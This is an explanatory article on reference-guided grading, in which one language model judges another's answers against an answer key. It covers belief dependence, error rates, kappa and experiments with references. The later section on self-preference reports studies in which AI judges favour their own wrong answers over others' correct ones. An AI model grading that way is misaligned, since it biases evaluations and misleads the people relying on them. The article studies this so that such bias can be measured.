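# Reference-guided grading: how far an answer key separates an AI judge's verdict from its own beliefs

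## What a reference answer is supposed to do for an AI judge

In reference-guided grading, one language model grades another's work with an answer key in view. The grading model is the *judge*, the text it grades is the *candidate answer*, and the key is the *reference answer*, or gold answer. Grading without a key is *reference-free*.

Developers use AI judges because they have far more free-text answers to mark than people can read. But a judge that mistakes a wrong answer for the right one will tend to accept the same wrong answer from another model. An answer key is meant to prevent this, so that the verdict no longer depends on what the judge itself would have answered.

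### How one model grades another

If the answer is a number or a name, a program can compare it with the key without a judge, and current practice often starts with this check. In *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026), for instance, a program checks answers to most search questions for an exact match, and a judge reviews only the answers that fail, to find correct ones that are worded differently.

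Programs simpler than an AI judge can easily misgrade free text, even when they have a reference answer. *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) gives the example of a question about how many albums a band would have released if it had released two and then released two more. One candidate answer is "4", and the other is a sentence fragment that repeats the band's name and breaks off. The reference is a full sentence that gives the total as four. Seven automatic measures of text similarity, some of which just count shared words, all scored the fragment as closer to the reference than the correct answer. The judge model that Zhu and colleagues trained gave "4" ten points and the fragment one.

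An AI judge receives a text prompt and returns a response. *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey of the field by Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), lists the inputs as the item to grade, the criteria, the mode of grading and, optionally, references. The judge returns a result and sometimes an explanation or advice on how to improve the answer. There are two main modes. In *single grading*, the judge sees one candidate answer and returns a score or a verdict of correct or incorrect. In *pairwise grading*, it sees two and picks the better one or declares a tie. The two modes can give conflicting results. For example, a judge may give one answer 5 points and another 4, but prefer the second when it sees them side by side.

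A reference-guided prompt for single grading can be short. The one in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) contains the question, the reference and the candidate answer, each between labelled markers. The judge must ignore the candidate's reasoning and any external knowledge, and accept the candidate only if its final answer means the same as the reference in the context of the question. It must end with "True" or "False" so that a program can read the result. The prompt in *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) includes the blunter instruction "Do not solve the puzzle yourself". There the judge returns a match or a non-match with one sentence of explanation, and a candidate that hedges between several solutions counts as a non-match.

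For pairwise grading, the instruction changes a little. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), which covers tasks with no single checkable answer, has the judge choose the output more similar to the reference.

### Where the method came from

The term "reference-guided grading" comes from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from creative writing to mathematics, and the judge they studied most closely was OpenAI's GPT-4. They described pairwise comparison, single answer grading and reference-guided grading as variants that could be combined. They added the reference answer because GPT-4 kept making mistakes when it graded mathematics and reasoning.

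Some of those mistakes were on easy questions. One was to find the total cost of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. GPT-4 gave the correct total, $280, when it was given only the question. When it judged two candidate answers, $115 and $295, it worked through the sum, got $295 and declared that answer correct.

Zheng and colleagues then ran a small test on ten mathematics questions, showing each pair of candidate answers in both orders, for a total of 20 gradings. With the default prompt, GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct in 14 of them. When the prompt told it to solve the problem itself before grading, the failures fell to 6, and in many cases GPT-4's own working repeated the error in the candidate answer. With a reference answer, the failures fell to 3.

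GPT-4 wrote that reference in a separate step, without seeing the candidates. This makes it a *self-generated reference*, one that the judge writes and nobody checks, rather than an answer key in the usual sense. It could keep a wrong candidate answer from misleading the judge, but it couldn't help with a question that GPT-4 got wrong on its own. Ten questions is a very small sample, but the drop from 14 to 3 shows that a judge can misgrade answers to a question it can solve, which is a different problem from being unable to solve it.

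### The judge's belief

Write x for the question, c for the candidate answer and r for the reference answer. Write b for the judge's *belief*, meaning the answer it gives when asked x directly, with no reference in view. (The word describes an output and implies nothing about the model's inner life.) The hope behind reference-guided grading is that the verdict v depends on three things only:

v = J(x, c, r)

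Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, write the verdict in nearly this form, and they hold that an ideal judge relies on the reference it receives and not on prior knowledge. Badshah and Sajjad (2024), in *Reference-Guided Verdict*, use the same three inputs. But the model that compares c with r is also the model that holds an opinion about x, and an instruction to ignore that opinion does not delete it. In practice the formula has a fourth term:

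v = J(x, c, r, b)

*Belief dependence* is the degree to which v would change if b changed while x, c and r stayed the same. For one verdict, it is either present or absent; over many questions, it is the share of verdicts that would flip. A judge with no belief dependence would give the same verdict whether or not it could answer the question. Experimenters cannot easily change one belief in a model without changing others, so they usually compare questions the judge answers correctly with questions it gets wrong, or they change r and see whether v changes accordingly.

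In 2023, Zhu and colleagues described a related idea they called "knowledge bias", a judge's over-reliance on what it learned in training. When they had GPT-4 grade the same material with and without a reference, its scores and judgments differed for most samples. References therefore change verdicts, but this result alone doesn't establish that they make them more accurate.

An invented question shows where the judge's own belief does harm. A shop raises the price of a 200-euro coat by 10%, then cuts the new price by 10%. What does the coat cost now? The correct answer is 198 euros, because the rise takes the price to 220 and the cut then removes 22. Suppose the reference answer is 198, but the judge believes the answer is 200 because it mistakenly thinks the two changes cancel.

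| Candidate answer | What it matches | Verdict if the judge follows the reference | Verdict if the judge follows its belief | Error from following the belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 198 | the reference | correct | wrong | false rejection |
| 200 | the belief | wrong | correct | false acceptance |
| 180 | neither | wrong | wrong | none |

*False acceptance* is marking a wrong answer correct, and *false rejection* is marking a correct answer wrong. A judge that follows its own belief falsely accepts the answer 200, because it has made the same mistake as the candidate. People usually have this error in mind when they add a reference. The same belief also leads the judge to falsely reject the correct answer, 198. This second error is easier to overlook, and it means a model can lose points for being right where its judge is wrong.

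We can't tell from the answer of 180 whether the judge relied on the reference or its own belief, because it would mark the answer wrong either way. The same is true of every question where the judge's belief is equivalent to the reference. A judge can therefore appear to follow the reference perfectly on a test set of such questions and still have high belief dependence.

In pairwise grading, a judge can accept a wrong answer and reject a right one in a single verdict. Suppose the correct answer is 198 but the judge believes it is 200. If the judge compares 198 with 200 and follows its belief, it prefers the wrong answer. If it compares 198 with 180, neither matches its belief, so it may choose based on style or on which answer it read first.

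### Why a key should help, and what has to be true

With a reference, the judge only has to decide whether two short texts give the same price for the coat, instead of working out the price itself. This is much easier, and a model that cannot work out the price may still do it well. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends references for factual tasks where the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) proposes replacing multiple-choice tests with free answers that a judge matches against a key, and reports that judges without references agree poorly with human graders. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) traces much of this disagreement to questions that the judge cannot answer itself.

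Comparing is not always trivial, though. A candidate might correctly write that the coat now costs 1% less than it did at the start, but the judge needs the question and a little arithmetic to see that this matches 198. The judge is then solving part of the problem again, so its own beliefs can affect the verdict. A reference should save the judge the most work when the answer is short and has few natural phrasings.

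The whole arrangement rests on three conditions: the reference is right, it settles which answers are acceptable, and the judge follows it.

If the key for the coat question said 200, a judge that followed it exactly would fail every candidate that did the sum correctly. This is a realistic risk. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 references that GPT-4 had written for the mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench and found that 15 had either a wrong answer or a right answer with invalid reasoning.

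A key can also be correct without being the only correct answer. If the task is to name a prime number between 10 and 20 and the key lists 13, an answer of 17 is correct but doesn't match. The coat question has only one correct number, so the key is enough to grade it. For a legal question or a summary, the reference is one good answer among many, so similarity to it is only a rough guide to quality. Where no single answer is correct, graders often use a *rubric*, a list of criteria that the judge must apply.

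A judge is also supposed to follow the reference, but Lee and colleagues found that judges often disregard one that contradicts their own beliefs. An *override* is a verdict in which the judge follows its own belief instead of the reference.

The first and last conditions can conflict. When the key is wrong, a judge that overrides it can reach the right verdict, as Krumdick and colleagues observed. The definition of a correct verdict therefore matters. Lee and colleagues count a verdict as correct if it agrees with the reference in the prompt, even when they have deliberately made that reference false, while Krumdick and colleagues require agreement with human experts. The same override fails the first standard but may meet the second. The first standard is needed when a judge must apply a house rule or a recently changed fact, and the second when the aim is to find out how well a candidate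 model really performs.

### Counting the errors

The *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong answers that the judge marks correct, and the *false rejection rate* is the share of correct answers that it marks wrong. Krumdick and colleagues call them the false positive and false negative rates. Measuring either rate requires a trusted set of human grades to compare with the judge's.

Many studies give a single number instead, *Cohen's kappa*, which measures how far two graders agree beyond what chance would produce:

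κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the two graders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned "correct" and "wrong" at random in their usual proportions. p_e equals the product of the two graders' shares of "correct" plus the product of their shares of "wrong". A kappa of 1 means full agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

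Suppose human graders mark 60 of 100 answers correct and 40 wrong. The judge accepts 54 of the correct answers and 12 of the wrong ones, so its false rejection rate is 6/60, or 10%, and its false acceptance rate is 12/40, or 30%. The judge and the humans agree on 54 + 28 = 82 answers, so observed agreement is p_o = 0.82. The judge marks 66 answers correct and the humans mark 60, so the agreement expected by chance is p_e = 0.66 × 0.60 + 0.34 × 0.40 = 0.532. Kappa is then 0.288 / 0.468, or about 0.62, which means the judge achieves about 62% of the possible agreement beyond chance.

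Kappa is useful because raw agreement makes a judge look better than it is when nearly all the answers are correct. *LEGAL-UQA* (2024), a benchmark of constitutional law questions for Urdu speakers, compares 1,116 verdicts from an automated judge with human grades. The two agree on 89.16%, but accepting every answer would have produced 95.61% agreement, because the humans gave full credit to 1,067 of them. The judge rejected 109 of those correct answers (about 10%) and accepted 12 of the 49 wrong ones (about 24%), and its kappa is 0.336.

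Kappa's correction for chance can also look harsh. *Autorubric* (2026) reports kappas near 0, despite high accuracy, on criteria that almost every answer met. Of the answers graded on one such criterion, 93.1% met it, so a judge could reach 93% accuracy by marking it as met every time. A low kappa there may mean that the judge is bad or that the sample held too few failures to tell. Reporting the two error rates next to the raw counts makes it easier to see which.

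These figures measure belief dependence only if someone first sorts the questions by what the judge believes. Suppose a judge grades 1,000 wrong answers with a correct key beside each. For 900 of them, the judge's belief is right, and it rejects them all. For the other 100, the candidate makes the same mistake as the judge, which overrides the key and accepts all 100. The judge's overall false acceptance rate is 10%, but it is 100% on the answers for which the judge needed the key.

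## Measuring how much the judge relies on its own answer

To measure belief dependence, an evaluator first has to find out which questions the judge gets wrong. The simplest way is to ask the judge:

1. Give the judge each question alone, with no candidate answer and no reference, and record what it answers.
2. Mark those answers against a key that people have checked. Questions the judge got right are *known* and the others are *unknown*.
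3. Have the judge grade the candidate answers without a reference, then grade the same answers again with one.
4. Compare its verdicts with human grades, separately for known and unknown questions.

A judge that grades well when it knows the answer to a question and badly when it doesn't is probably relying on its own answers. If the difference shrinks when the judge gets a reference, the judge is using the reference where it previously used its own belief.

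Step 1 is complicated because a model may answer the same question differently on different tries. If the evaluator draws only one answer, a question the judge gets right half the time is assigned to a group by chance, which makes the difference between the groups look smaller than it is. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) drew 64 answers per question from each model and used the share that were correct.

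### The *No Free Labels* experiment

Krumdick and colleagues made this comparison in *No Free Labels*. The figures below come from its April 2026 revision and differ from those published in 2025.

The researchers used 200 questions. Experts at a financial services company wrote 160 of them, on business and finance, along with reference answers that their colleagues checked. The other 40 were the mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, and the researchers corrected the faulty references by hand. Candidate models produced 1,200 answers, and three people graded each one. The five judges were OpenAI's GPT-4o and four models with downloadable weights. The smallest of these four, Qwen 2.5 7B, has about seven billion parameters. The judges had also answered the questions as candidates, so the human grades showed which questions each judge had answered correctly.

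This table gives each judge's agreement with the human graders in pairwise grading, measured by Cohen's kappa. The gap is kappa on known questions minus kappa on unknown ones.

| Judge (pairwise) | No reference: known | No reference: unknown | Gap | Human reference: known | Human reference: unknown | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
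| Phi-4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.21 |

Kappa is easier to understand as percentage agreement. If the better answer comes first in about half the pairs, chance agreement is about 50%, and a kappa of 0.78 means that GPT-4o picked the same answer as the humans in about 89% of pairs. On the questions it didn't know, agreement was about 65%. Phi-4 did slightly worse than chance on the questions it didn't know. With a human-written reference, GPT-4o's agreement rose to about 92% on the unknown questions and 96% on the known ones.

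In single grading, kappas without a reference were lower:

| Judge (single) | No reference: known | No reference: unknown | Gap | Human reference: known | Human reference: unknown | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.81 | −0.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.56 | −0.02 |
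| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.65 | −0.22 |

On questions they didn't know, all the judges scored 0.18 or lower without a reference and 0.56 or higher with one. The individual figures are rough because a good model fails few questions. GPT-4o, for example, scored 0.16 (±0.14) without a reference and 0.81 (±0.13) with one. But the increase is far larger than the margins, and Krumdick and colleagues found it again when they repeated the single grading with a second set of prompts.

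### A small judge with a key against a large one without

Across all questions in single grading, Qwen 2.5 7B with a human reference reached a kappa of 0.63, while GPT-4o without one reached 0.47. All five judges did better with the reference than GPT-4o did without it. In pairwise grading, Qwen scored 0.85 on F1, another measure of agreement, and GPT-4o scored 0.82, a difference within the margins of error.

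So someone with a fixed budget may gain more by paying experts to write and check a key than by paying for a stronger judge. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports a similar result from comparing judges that see only a system's output with judges that also see the material the output should agree with. It uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. The best judge without the material scored 0.587, and the worst judge with it scored 0.775. Source material differs from an answer key because the judge still has to find the relevant passage, but both give the judge facts it would otherwise have to supply.

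A grader still has to understand the reference to use it well. Krumdick and colleagues also tried programs that picked whichever answer was more similar to the human reference. In pairwise grading, the best word-overlap measure reached a kappa of 0.28, and the best of five *embedding models*, which compare texts using numerical representations of their meaning, reached 0.35. Even the weakest AI judge did much better with the same reference.

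### What the gap measures

The gap is how much less a judge agrees with people on questions it can't answer correctly than on questions it can. Giving GPT-4o a reference answer cut its gap in pairwise grading by about four fifths, from 0.48 to 0.09. The gap is evidence that a judge relies on its own beliefs, but it doesn't measure that reliance directly, because the experiment didn't change GPT-4o's beliefs to see which verdicts would flip.

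A small gap can also mean that the judge grades badly whether or not it knows the answer. This is why Yi 1.5 34B had the smallest gap without a reference in both modes. With the reference, its pairwise kappa more than doubled on known questions and more than quadrupled on unknown ones, yet its gap grew slightly. An evaluator who looked only at the gap would conclude that the reference had failed, so reports should always give both kappas alongside the gap.

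The 0.09 that remained for GPT-4o has at least two possible causes. The judge may sometimes have overridden the reference. It may also have been less accurate at comparing answers with the reference on questions it didn't understand, for example when a candidate reached the right figure by an unfamiliar route. Krumdick and colleagues' design cannot separate these causes because the human reference was always correct.

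### Could something else explain it?

The questions a judge gets wrong tend to be hard, and hard questions may be difficult to grade for reasons unrelated to the judge's own belief about the answer.

Zhou and colleagues had 15 models judge answers to more than 4,400 questions without references. They rated each question's difficulty by how often all the models solved it. As questions got harder, judges rejected more correct answers, but their ability to catch wrong answers showed no clear trend. That ability depended more on which model wrote the answer, since strong models' mistakes were harder to spot than weak models'. Difficulty alone can therefore lower a judge's agreement with people on the unknown questions.

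However, some of the difficulty effect arises because judges rely on their own answers. When Zhou and colleagues examined the false rejections, they found judges making mistakes while working through the problem. A reference should prevent a judge from solving a hard question wrongly and then marking down a correct candidate answer for disagreeing with its own.

A model that can't solve a problem can sometimes still grade it. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult mathematics, had three models check their own solutions step by step. Each model graded a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. But this shows only that the models did better than a judge that approves every step, since such a judge would be right exactly as often as the steps were.

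#### The share of correct answers

Other models tend to do well on the questions a judge can answer and badly on the ones it can't. The two groups of questions therefore have different shares of correct candidate answers, and kappa changes with that share even if the judge's behaviour stays the same.

Take the judge from the earlier worked example, which falsely rejects 10% of correct answers and falsely accepts 30% of wrong ones. Suppose these rates never change:

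| Share of candidate answers that are correct | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88% | 0.47 |
| 60% | 82% | 0.62 |
| 10% | 72% | 0.28 |

If 60% of the answers to known questions and 10% of the answers to unknown questions were correct, this judge would show a gap of 0.34 even though its verdicts did not depend on its beliefs. That gap is larger than the 0.30 GPT-4o shows in single grading.

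The single-grading figures suggest that the mix of verdicts differs between the questions a judge knows and those it doesn't. With the human reference, GPT-4o's kappa was higher on questions it didn't know (0.81) than on those it did (0.59). Not knowing the answers is very unlikely to have made it a better grader, and its F1 scores for the two groups were almost equal, at 0.84 and 0.86. Without a reference, Yi 1.5 34B's kappa was 0.38 over all questions, but only 0.23 on the known ones and 0.18 on the unknown ones. The overall kappa can exceed both group kappas in this way only if the mix of verdicts differs between the groups.

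Other measures have the same weakness. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) made the known/unknown split for 11 judges without references and measured them by F1, which combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.89 on known questions and 0.33 on unknown ones. This gap doesn't by itself show that the judge relied on its own beliefs, because F1 also depends on how many of the answers being judged are correct. A judge that accepted every answer would get the same two scores if 80% of the answers were correct in the known group and 20% in the unknown group.

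Lin and colleagues then split the questions again by whether the candidate's answer was correct, and found that this made more difference to the judge's accuracy than whether the judge's own answer was correct. Most judges graded correct answers well and incorrect ones poorly, because they were too lenient. Averaged over all the tasks, the share of answers the judges marked correct was 11 to 22 percentage points above the true share. A lenient judge appears accurate on questions that most candidates get right, and these are mostly questions the judge itself answers correctly.

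To remove this effect, they used a *partial correlation*. For each question, let G record whether the judge answers it correctly, J whether the judge grades the candidate correctly, and A whether the candidate is correct. Writing r for the ordinary correlation between two of these, the correlation between G and J with A held fixed is

r(G,J | A) = (r(G,J) − r(G,A) · r(J,A)) / √((1 − r(G,A)²)(1 − r(J,A)²))

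Suppose answering and grading correlate at 0.35, answering and candidate correctness at 0.4, and grading and candidate correctness at 0.6. Controlling for candidate correctness, the partial correlation between answering and grading is 0.11 / 0.73, or about 0.15, so candidate correctness accounts for more than half of the original correlation. Lin and colleagues concluded that a judge's abilities to answer and to grade are only weakly related when it has no reference.

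Their conclusion is a reason not to take a known/unknown gap at face value, especially in single grading. It applies less to the pairwise figures, where the judge chooses between two answers instead of accepting or rejecting one. Leniency doesn't help the judge there, and chance agreement stays near 50% in both groups if the order is balanced. GPT-4o's pairwise gap of 0.48 therefore needs another explanation, and question difficulty is the main alternative to belief.

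#### The graders had the key too

The human graders in *No Free Labels* used the same references that the judges later received. They were told to grade only against the reference and treat it as correct, even if they noticed an error. A judge with that reference can agree with them partly because both used the same text.

One of the finance questions shows how this could matter. It asks for the loan-to-value ratio of a class of securities, meaning the amount lent divided by the value of the collateral. The reference reduces the appraised value by the portion of the loan that the sponsor must keep, then divides, and gets 34.53%. Dividing by the full appraised value gives 33.26%. The question mentions the sponsor's portion but doesn't say to subtract it. Under the instructions, a grader would mark 33.26% wrong. A judge without the reference might accept it, and would then disagree with the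 grader because it didn't know a convention rather than because it made a mistake.

Sharing a reference text with the graders probably explains only part of the judges' improvement. When Krumdick and colleagues gave judges references written by GPT-4o that people had confirmed as correct, the human-written references lost most of their advantage. If the shared text explained all of the improvement, a differently worded reference should have helped much less.

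#### What survives

Comparing the same judge on the same unknown questions, with and without a reference, avoids most of these problems. GPT-4o's pairwise kappa on those questions rose from 0.30 to 0.83 with a reference. The questions, candidate answers and human grades were the same both times, so neither difficulty nor the share of correct answers can explain the rise, though the shared reference may have inflated it. On the known questions, kappa rose by only 0.14, but there was also less room to improve.

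An evaluator who wants a cleaner test can take the same steps with a few changes:

- Report false acceptance and false rejection rates for each group, since neither changes merely because the share of correct answers does.
- Use several judges, and look at questions that some of them know and others don't. The question's difficulty is then the same for all of them.
- Let some of the human graders work without the reference, at least on a sample, to see how often their grades change.

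### What belief dependence does to a score

An evaluator usually wants a score for each candidate model, and sometimes a ranking. Random grading errors would make the scores less precise, but a judge's mistaken beliefs are worse because they favour particular models.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistake. They compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

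They then used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. This is the extreme case of belief dependence, because the verdict depends only on whether the candidate's answer matches the judge's belief. Each judge scored models less accurate than itself too high, often by the most when they came from the same company, and scored models more accurate than itself too low.

Arithmetic explains both effects. A candidate gains a point it hasn't earned whenever it repeats one of the judge's mistakes. It loses a point it has earned whenever it is right and the judge is wrong. So

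judged score − true score = mistakes shared with the judge − correct answers where the judge is wrong

Suppose a judge answers 100 questions, gets 70 right and 30 wrong, and its answers become the key for three invented candidates:

| Candidate | Right where the judge is right | Right where the judge is wrong | Same mistake as the judge | True score | Judged score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, same family | 47 | 3 | 21 | 50 | 68 |
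| Weaker model, unrelated | 44 | 6 | 14 | 50 | 58 |
| Stronger model | 68 | 22 | 5 | 90 | 73 |

The two weaker models are equally accurate, but the one related to the judge scores ten points higher on this key because it shares more of the judge's mistakes. The stronger model's true lead over that related model is 40 points, but its lead on this key is only five. A model that answered everything correctly would score only 70, the judge's accuracy, while an exact copy of the judge would score 100.

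Real judges without a reference show a milder form of this pattern, because they read the candidate's reasoning and may revise their own answers, and because free-text questions allow more ways to be wrong than three fixed options. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had models check worked solutions on nine benchmarks without an answer key. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and their own model family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

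Choosing a judge from a different company than the candidate's helps, but perhaps not by much. In Kim and colleagues' regression, sharing a company raised agreement on errors by only about two percentage points on Helm and seven on the other leaderboard. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

A panel of judges has the same limit. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By a standard formula, n judges with average correlation ρ are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, so these ten are worth 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5. Errors were more strongly correlated among the most accurate judges, even across providers. If nine judges in ten accept an answer, they may have reached the same wrong belief from similar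 training. Adding an eleventh judge will do little to reveal that mistake, but a correct answer key could.

### When the judge grades its own answers

A judge's verdict should depend most on its own beliefs when it grades its own answers, because those answers are likely to match what it believes. Researchers call a judge's tendency to favour its own output *self-preference*.

Some self-preference is justified, since a good model's answers often are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used questions with checkable answers to separate justified from unjustified self-preference. It examined pairs in which the judge's own answer was wrong and another model's was right, and gave the judge no answer key. Qwen2.5-72B, the most accurate of the 11 judges, still preferred its own wrong answer in 86% of such pairs on a set of mathematics problems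 and in 73% on general knowledge questions. Stronger models were wrong less often, but when they were wrong they tended to favour themselves more. Writing out long reasoning before the verdict reduced this unjustified self-preference.

These figures may overstate how much a judge favours an answer because it is its own, since the judge might favour almost any wrong answer to a question it can't solve. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Across their repeats of four earlier studies, about 90% of the measured self-preference remained after the swap, so most of it did not depend on who wrote the answer.

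A judge with a firm but mistaken belief should favour wrong answers that match its own over wrong answers that don't. Roytburg and colleagues reran their test using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and their results hardly changed, though they were less precise. This suggests that many judges were guessing on unknown questions instead of following a definite belief. A reference should be more useful to a judge that is guessing, since that judge has no answer of its own to give up.

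Larger models kept more of their self-preference. On the 20 mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-72B got wrong, it gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 54% and other models' wrong answers 34%. Twenty problems is a small sample, but the model showed a similar difference on 50 general knowledge questions.

Newer models still favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers without knowing which model wrote each one. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. The preference appeared both with and without a rubric of five general criteria, such as accuracy and completeness. The study had no answer key, so its figures can't show whether the judges were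 repeating their own medical mistakes or favouring their own writing style.

An answer key reduces self-preference, at least in the older models that Krumdick and colleagues tested. Without a key, judges accepted their own wrong answers much more often than other models' wrong answers. A human-written key lowered both rates and narrowed the gap between them, but didn't close it. When the judge wrote the key itself, the gap stayed large, as one would expect from a key that contains the judge's own mistakes. Evaluators who must use a model to grade itself or a closely related model should therefore measure separately how often the judge accepts that model's wrong answers, even with a good key in the prompt.

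## Grading when no verified answer exists

Evaluators often have no good answer key to put in the prompt. Writing one is slow. The finance experts who worked with Krumdick and colleagues needed about an hour to create, clean and check each question and its reference answer. An evaluator with thousands of questions may have to let the judge grade without references or get them from a model.

### What judges do without a reference

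In experiments in three languages, Kranti and Vajjala (2026, *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*) measured what each judge knew about the task, then tested how its verdicts changed when they added a reference answer and varied its position in the prompt. Without a reference, the judges tended to give credit to wrong answers. In some settings, adding a reference flipped up to 85% of the verdicts between correct and incorrect.

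The 85% is a maximum, and a flipped verdict isn't necessarily a better one. But Kranti and Vajjala compared a subset with human labels and found that the changes generally agreed with them. If that also holds in the setting that produced the 85%, the judge there was less accurate without a reference than a coin toss.

Stronger models still grade less reliably without an answer key. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 had a kappa of 0.98 when given the answer key and 0.56 without it.

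A simple model of a judge without a reference helps explain where the errors come from. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, assume that such a judge works out its own answer and accepts the candidate only if the two match. Let s be the share of questions the judge solves, and m the chance that its own answer matches a candidate answer that is wrong. The judge's false rejection rate is then 1 − s and its false acceptance rate is m. Its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is

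AUC = ½ (1 + s − m)

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance. If a question has k possible answers and the judge's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong ones, m = (1 − s)/(k − 1). A judge that solves 70% of four-option questions would then have m = 0.1 and an AUC of 0.8. If it solved just as many questions but shared the candidate's mistakes more often, so that m was 0.4, its AUC would fall to 0.65. At m = 0.7 its AUC would be 0.5, no better than chance.

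When mistakes are evenly spread, the AUC is above chance only if s is greater than 1/k, the share the judge would get right by guessing. Chen and colleagues tested judges on answers from an AI agent while a program was revising the agent's written instructions. The judges' AUC was at chance on research mathematics, where they could solve very little, and usable on factual questions and graduate-level science.

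Under the model, a judge should rarely accept a wrong free-text answer, because two wrong answers of this kind seldom coincide and m should therefore be close to zero. Kranti and Vajjala found the opposite, as did Lin and colleagues in the experiments on lenient judges described above. The likely reason is that a real judge reads the candidate answer before settling on an answer of its own, as in GPT-4's mistake over the price of ten books.

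A substitute for a verified key has to supply answers the judge doesn't know and keep candidate answers from misleading the judge, but not every substitute does both.

### A reference the judge writes itself

The easiest substitute to get is a reference the judge writes itself, as GPT-4 did for MT-Bench. This protects the judge from being misled by a candidate answer but adds no knowledge, because the reference r is the same as the judge's belief b.

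A reference that repeats the judge's own mistake can even make its grading worse. In the earlier coat question, suppose the judge believes the answer is 200 instead of 198. Without a reference, a candidate answer that shows its working (220 minus 22 is 198) might lead the judge to correct its mistake. If the prompt gives 200 as the correct answer, the judge has a reason to reject the same working.

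Krumdick and colleagues tested self-generated references in the experiment that compared judges on questions they could and couldn't answer. These are the kappas for pairwise grading:

| Judge | Known questions: no reference | Known questions: own reference | Unknown questions: no reference | Unknown questions: own reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
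| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

All five judges did better with their own reference on known questions, but on unknown questions four did worse and Phi-4 stayed the same. GPT-4o fell from 0.30 (±0.09) to 0.16 (±0.08) on unknown questions, whereas a human-written reference had raised it to 0.83. The individual drops are within or close to the margins of error, so the evidence is mostly that four judges all got worse. In single grading, however, Llama and Qwen gained about 0.1 on unknown questions from their own references, perhaps because having any reference to compare with made them less lenient.

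Whether a judge grades better overall with a key it wrote itself depends on how many of the questions it can answer. In pairwise grading, GPT-4o gained 0.08 on questions it could answer and lost 0.14 on those it couldn't. If those changes held for any mix of questions, the gains and losses would cancel out when it could answer about 64% of them. The same calculation gives 64% for Qwen, 36% for Llama and 33% for Yi. These figures are very rough, but they suggest that a judge that can't answer most of the questions shouldn't write its own key.

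Lin and colleagues found a similar threshold in single grading. They gave each of their 11 judges its own earlier answer as the reference and told it to solve the problem again, then compare its new answer with both the reference and the candidate answer. On MMLU-Pro, this improved F1 only for judges that answered more than about half the questions correctly. Lin and colleagues expect the threshold to differ on other datasets.

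That result compares whole models, but the partial correlation between answering and grading gives evidence at the level of single questions. Self-generated references raised this correlation by about 0.35 on average, and from 0.28 to 0.57 for Llama 3.1 405B on MMLU-Pro. Whether a judge graded a question correctly became more closely tied to whether it had answered that question correctly.

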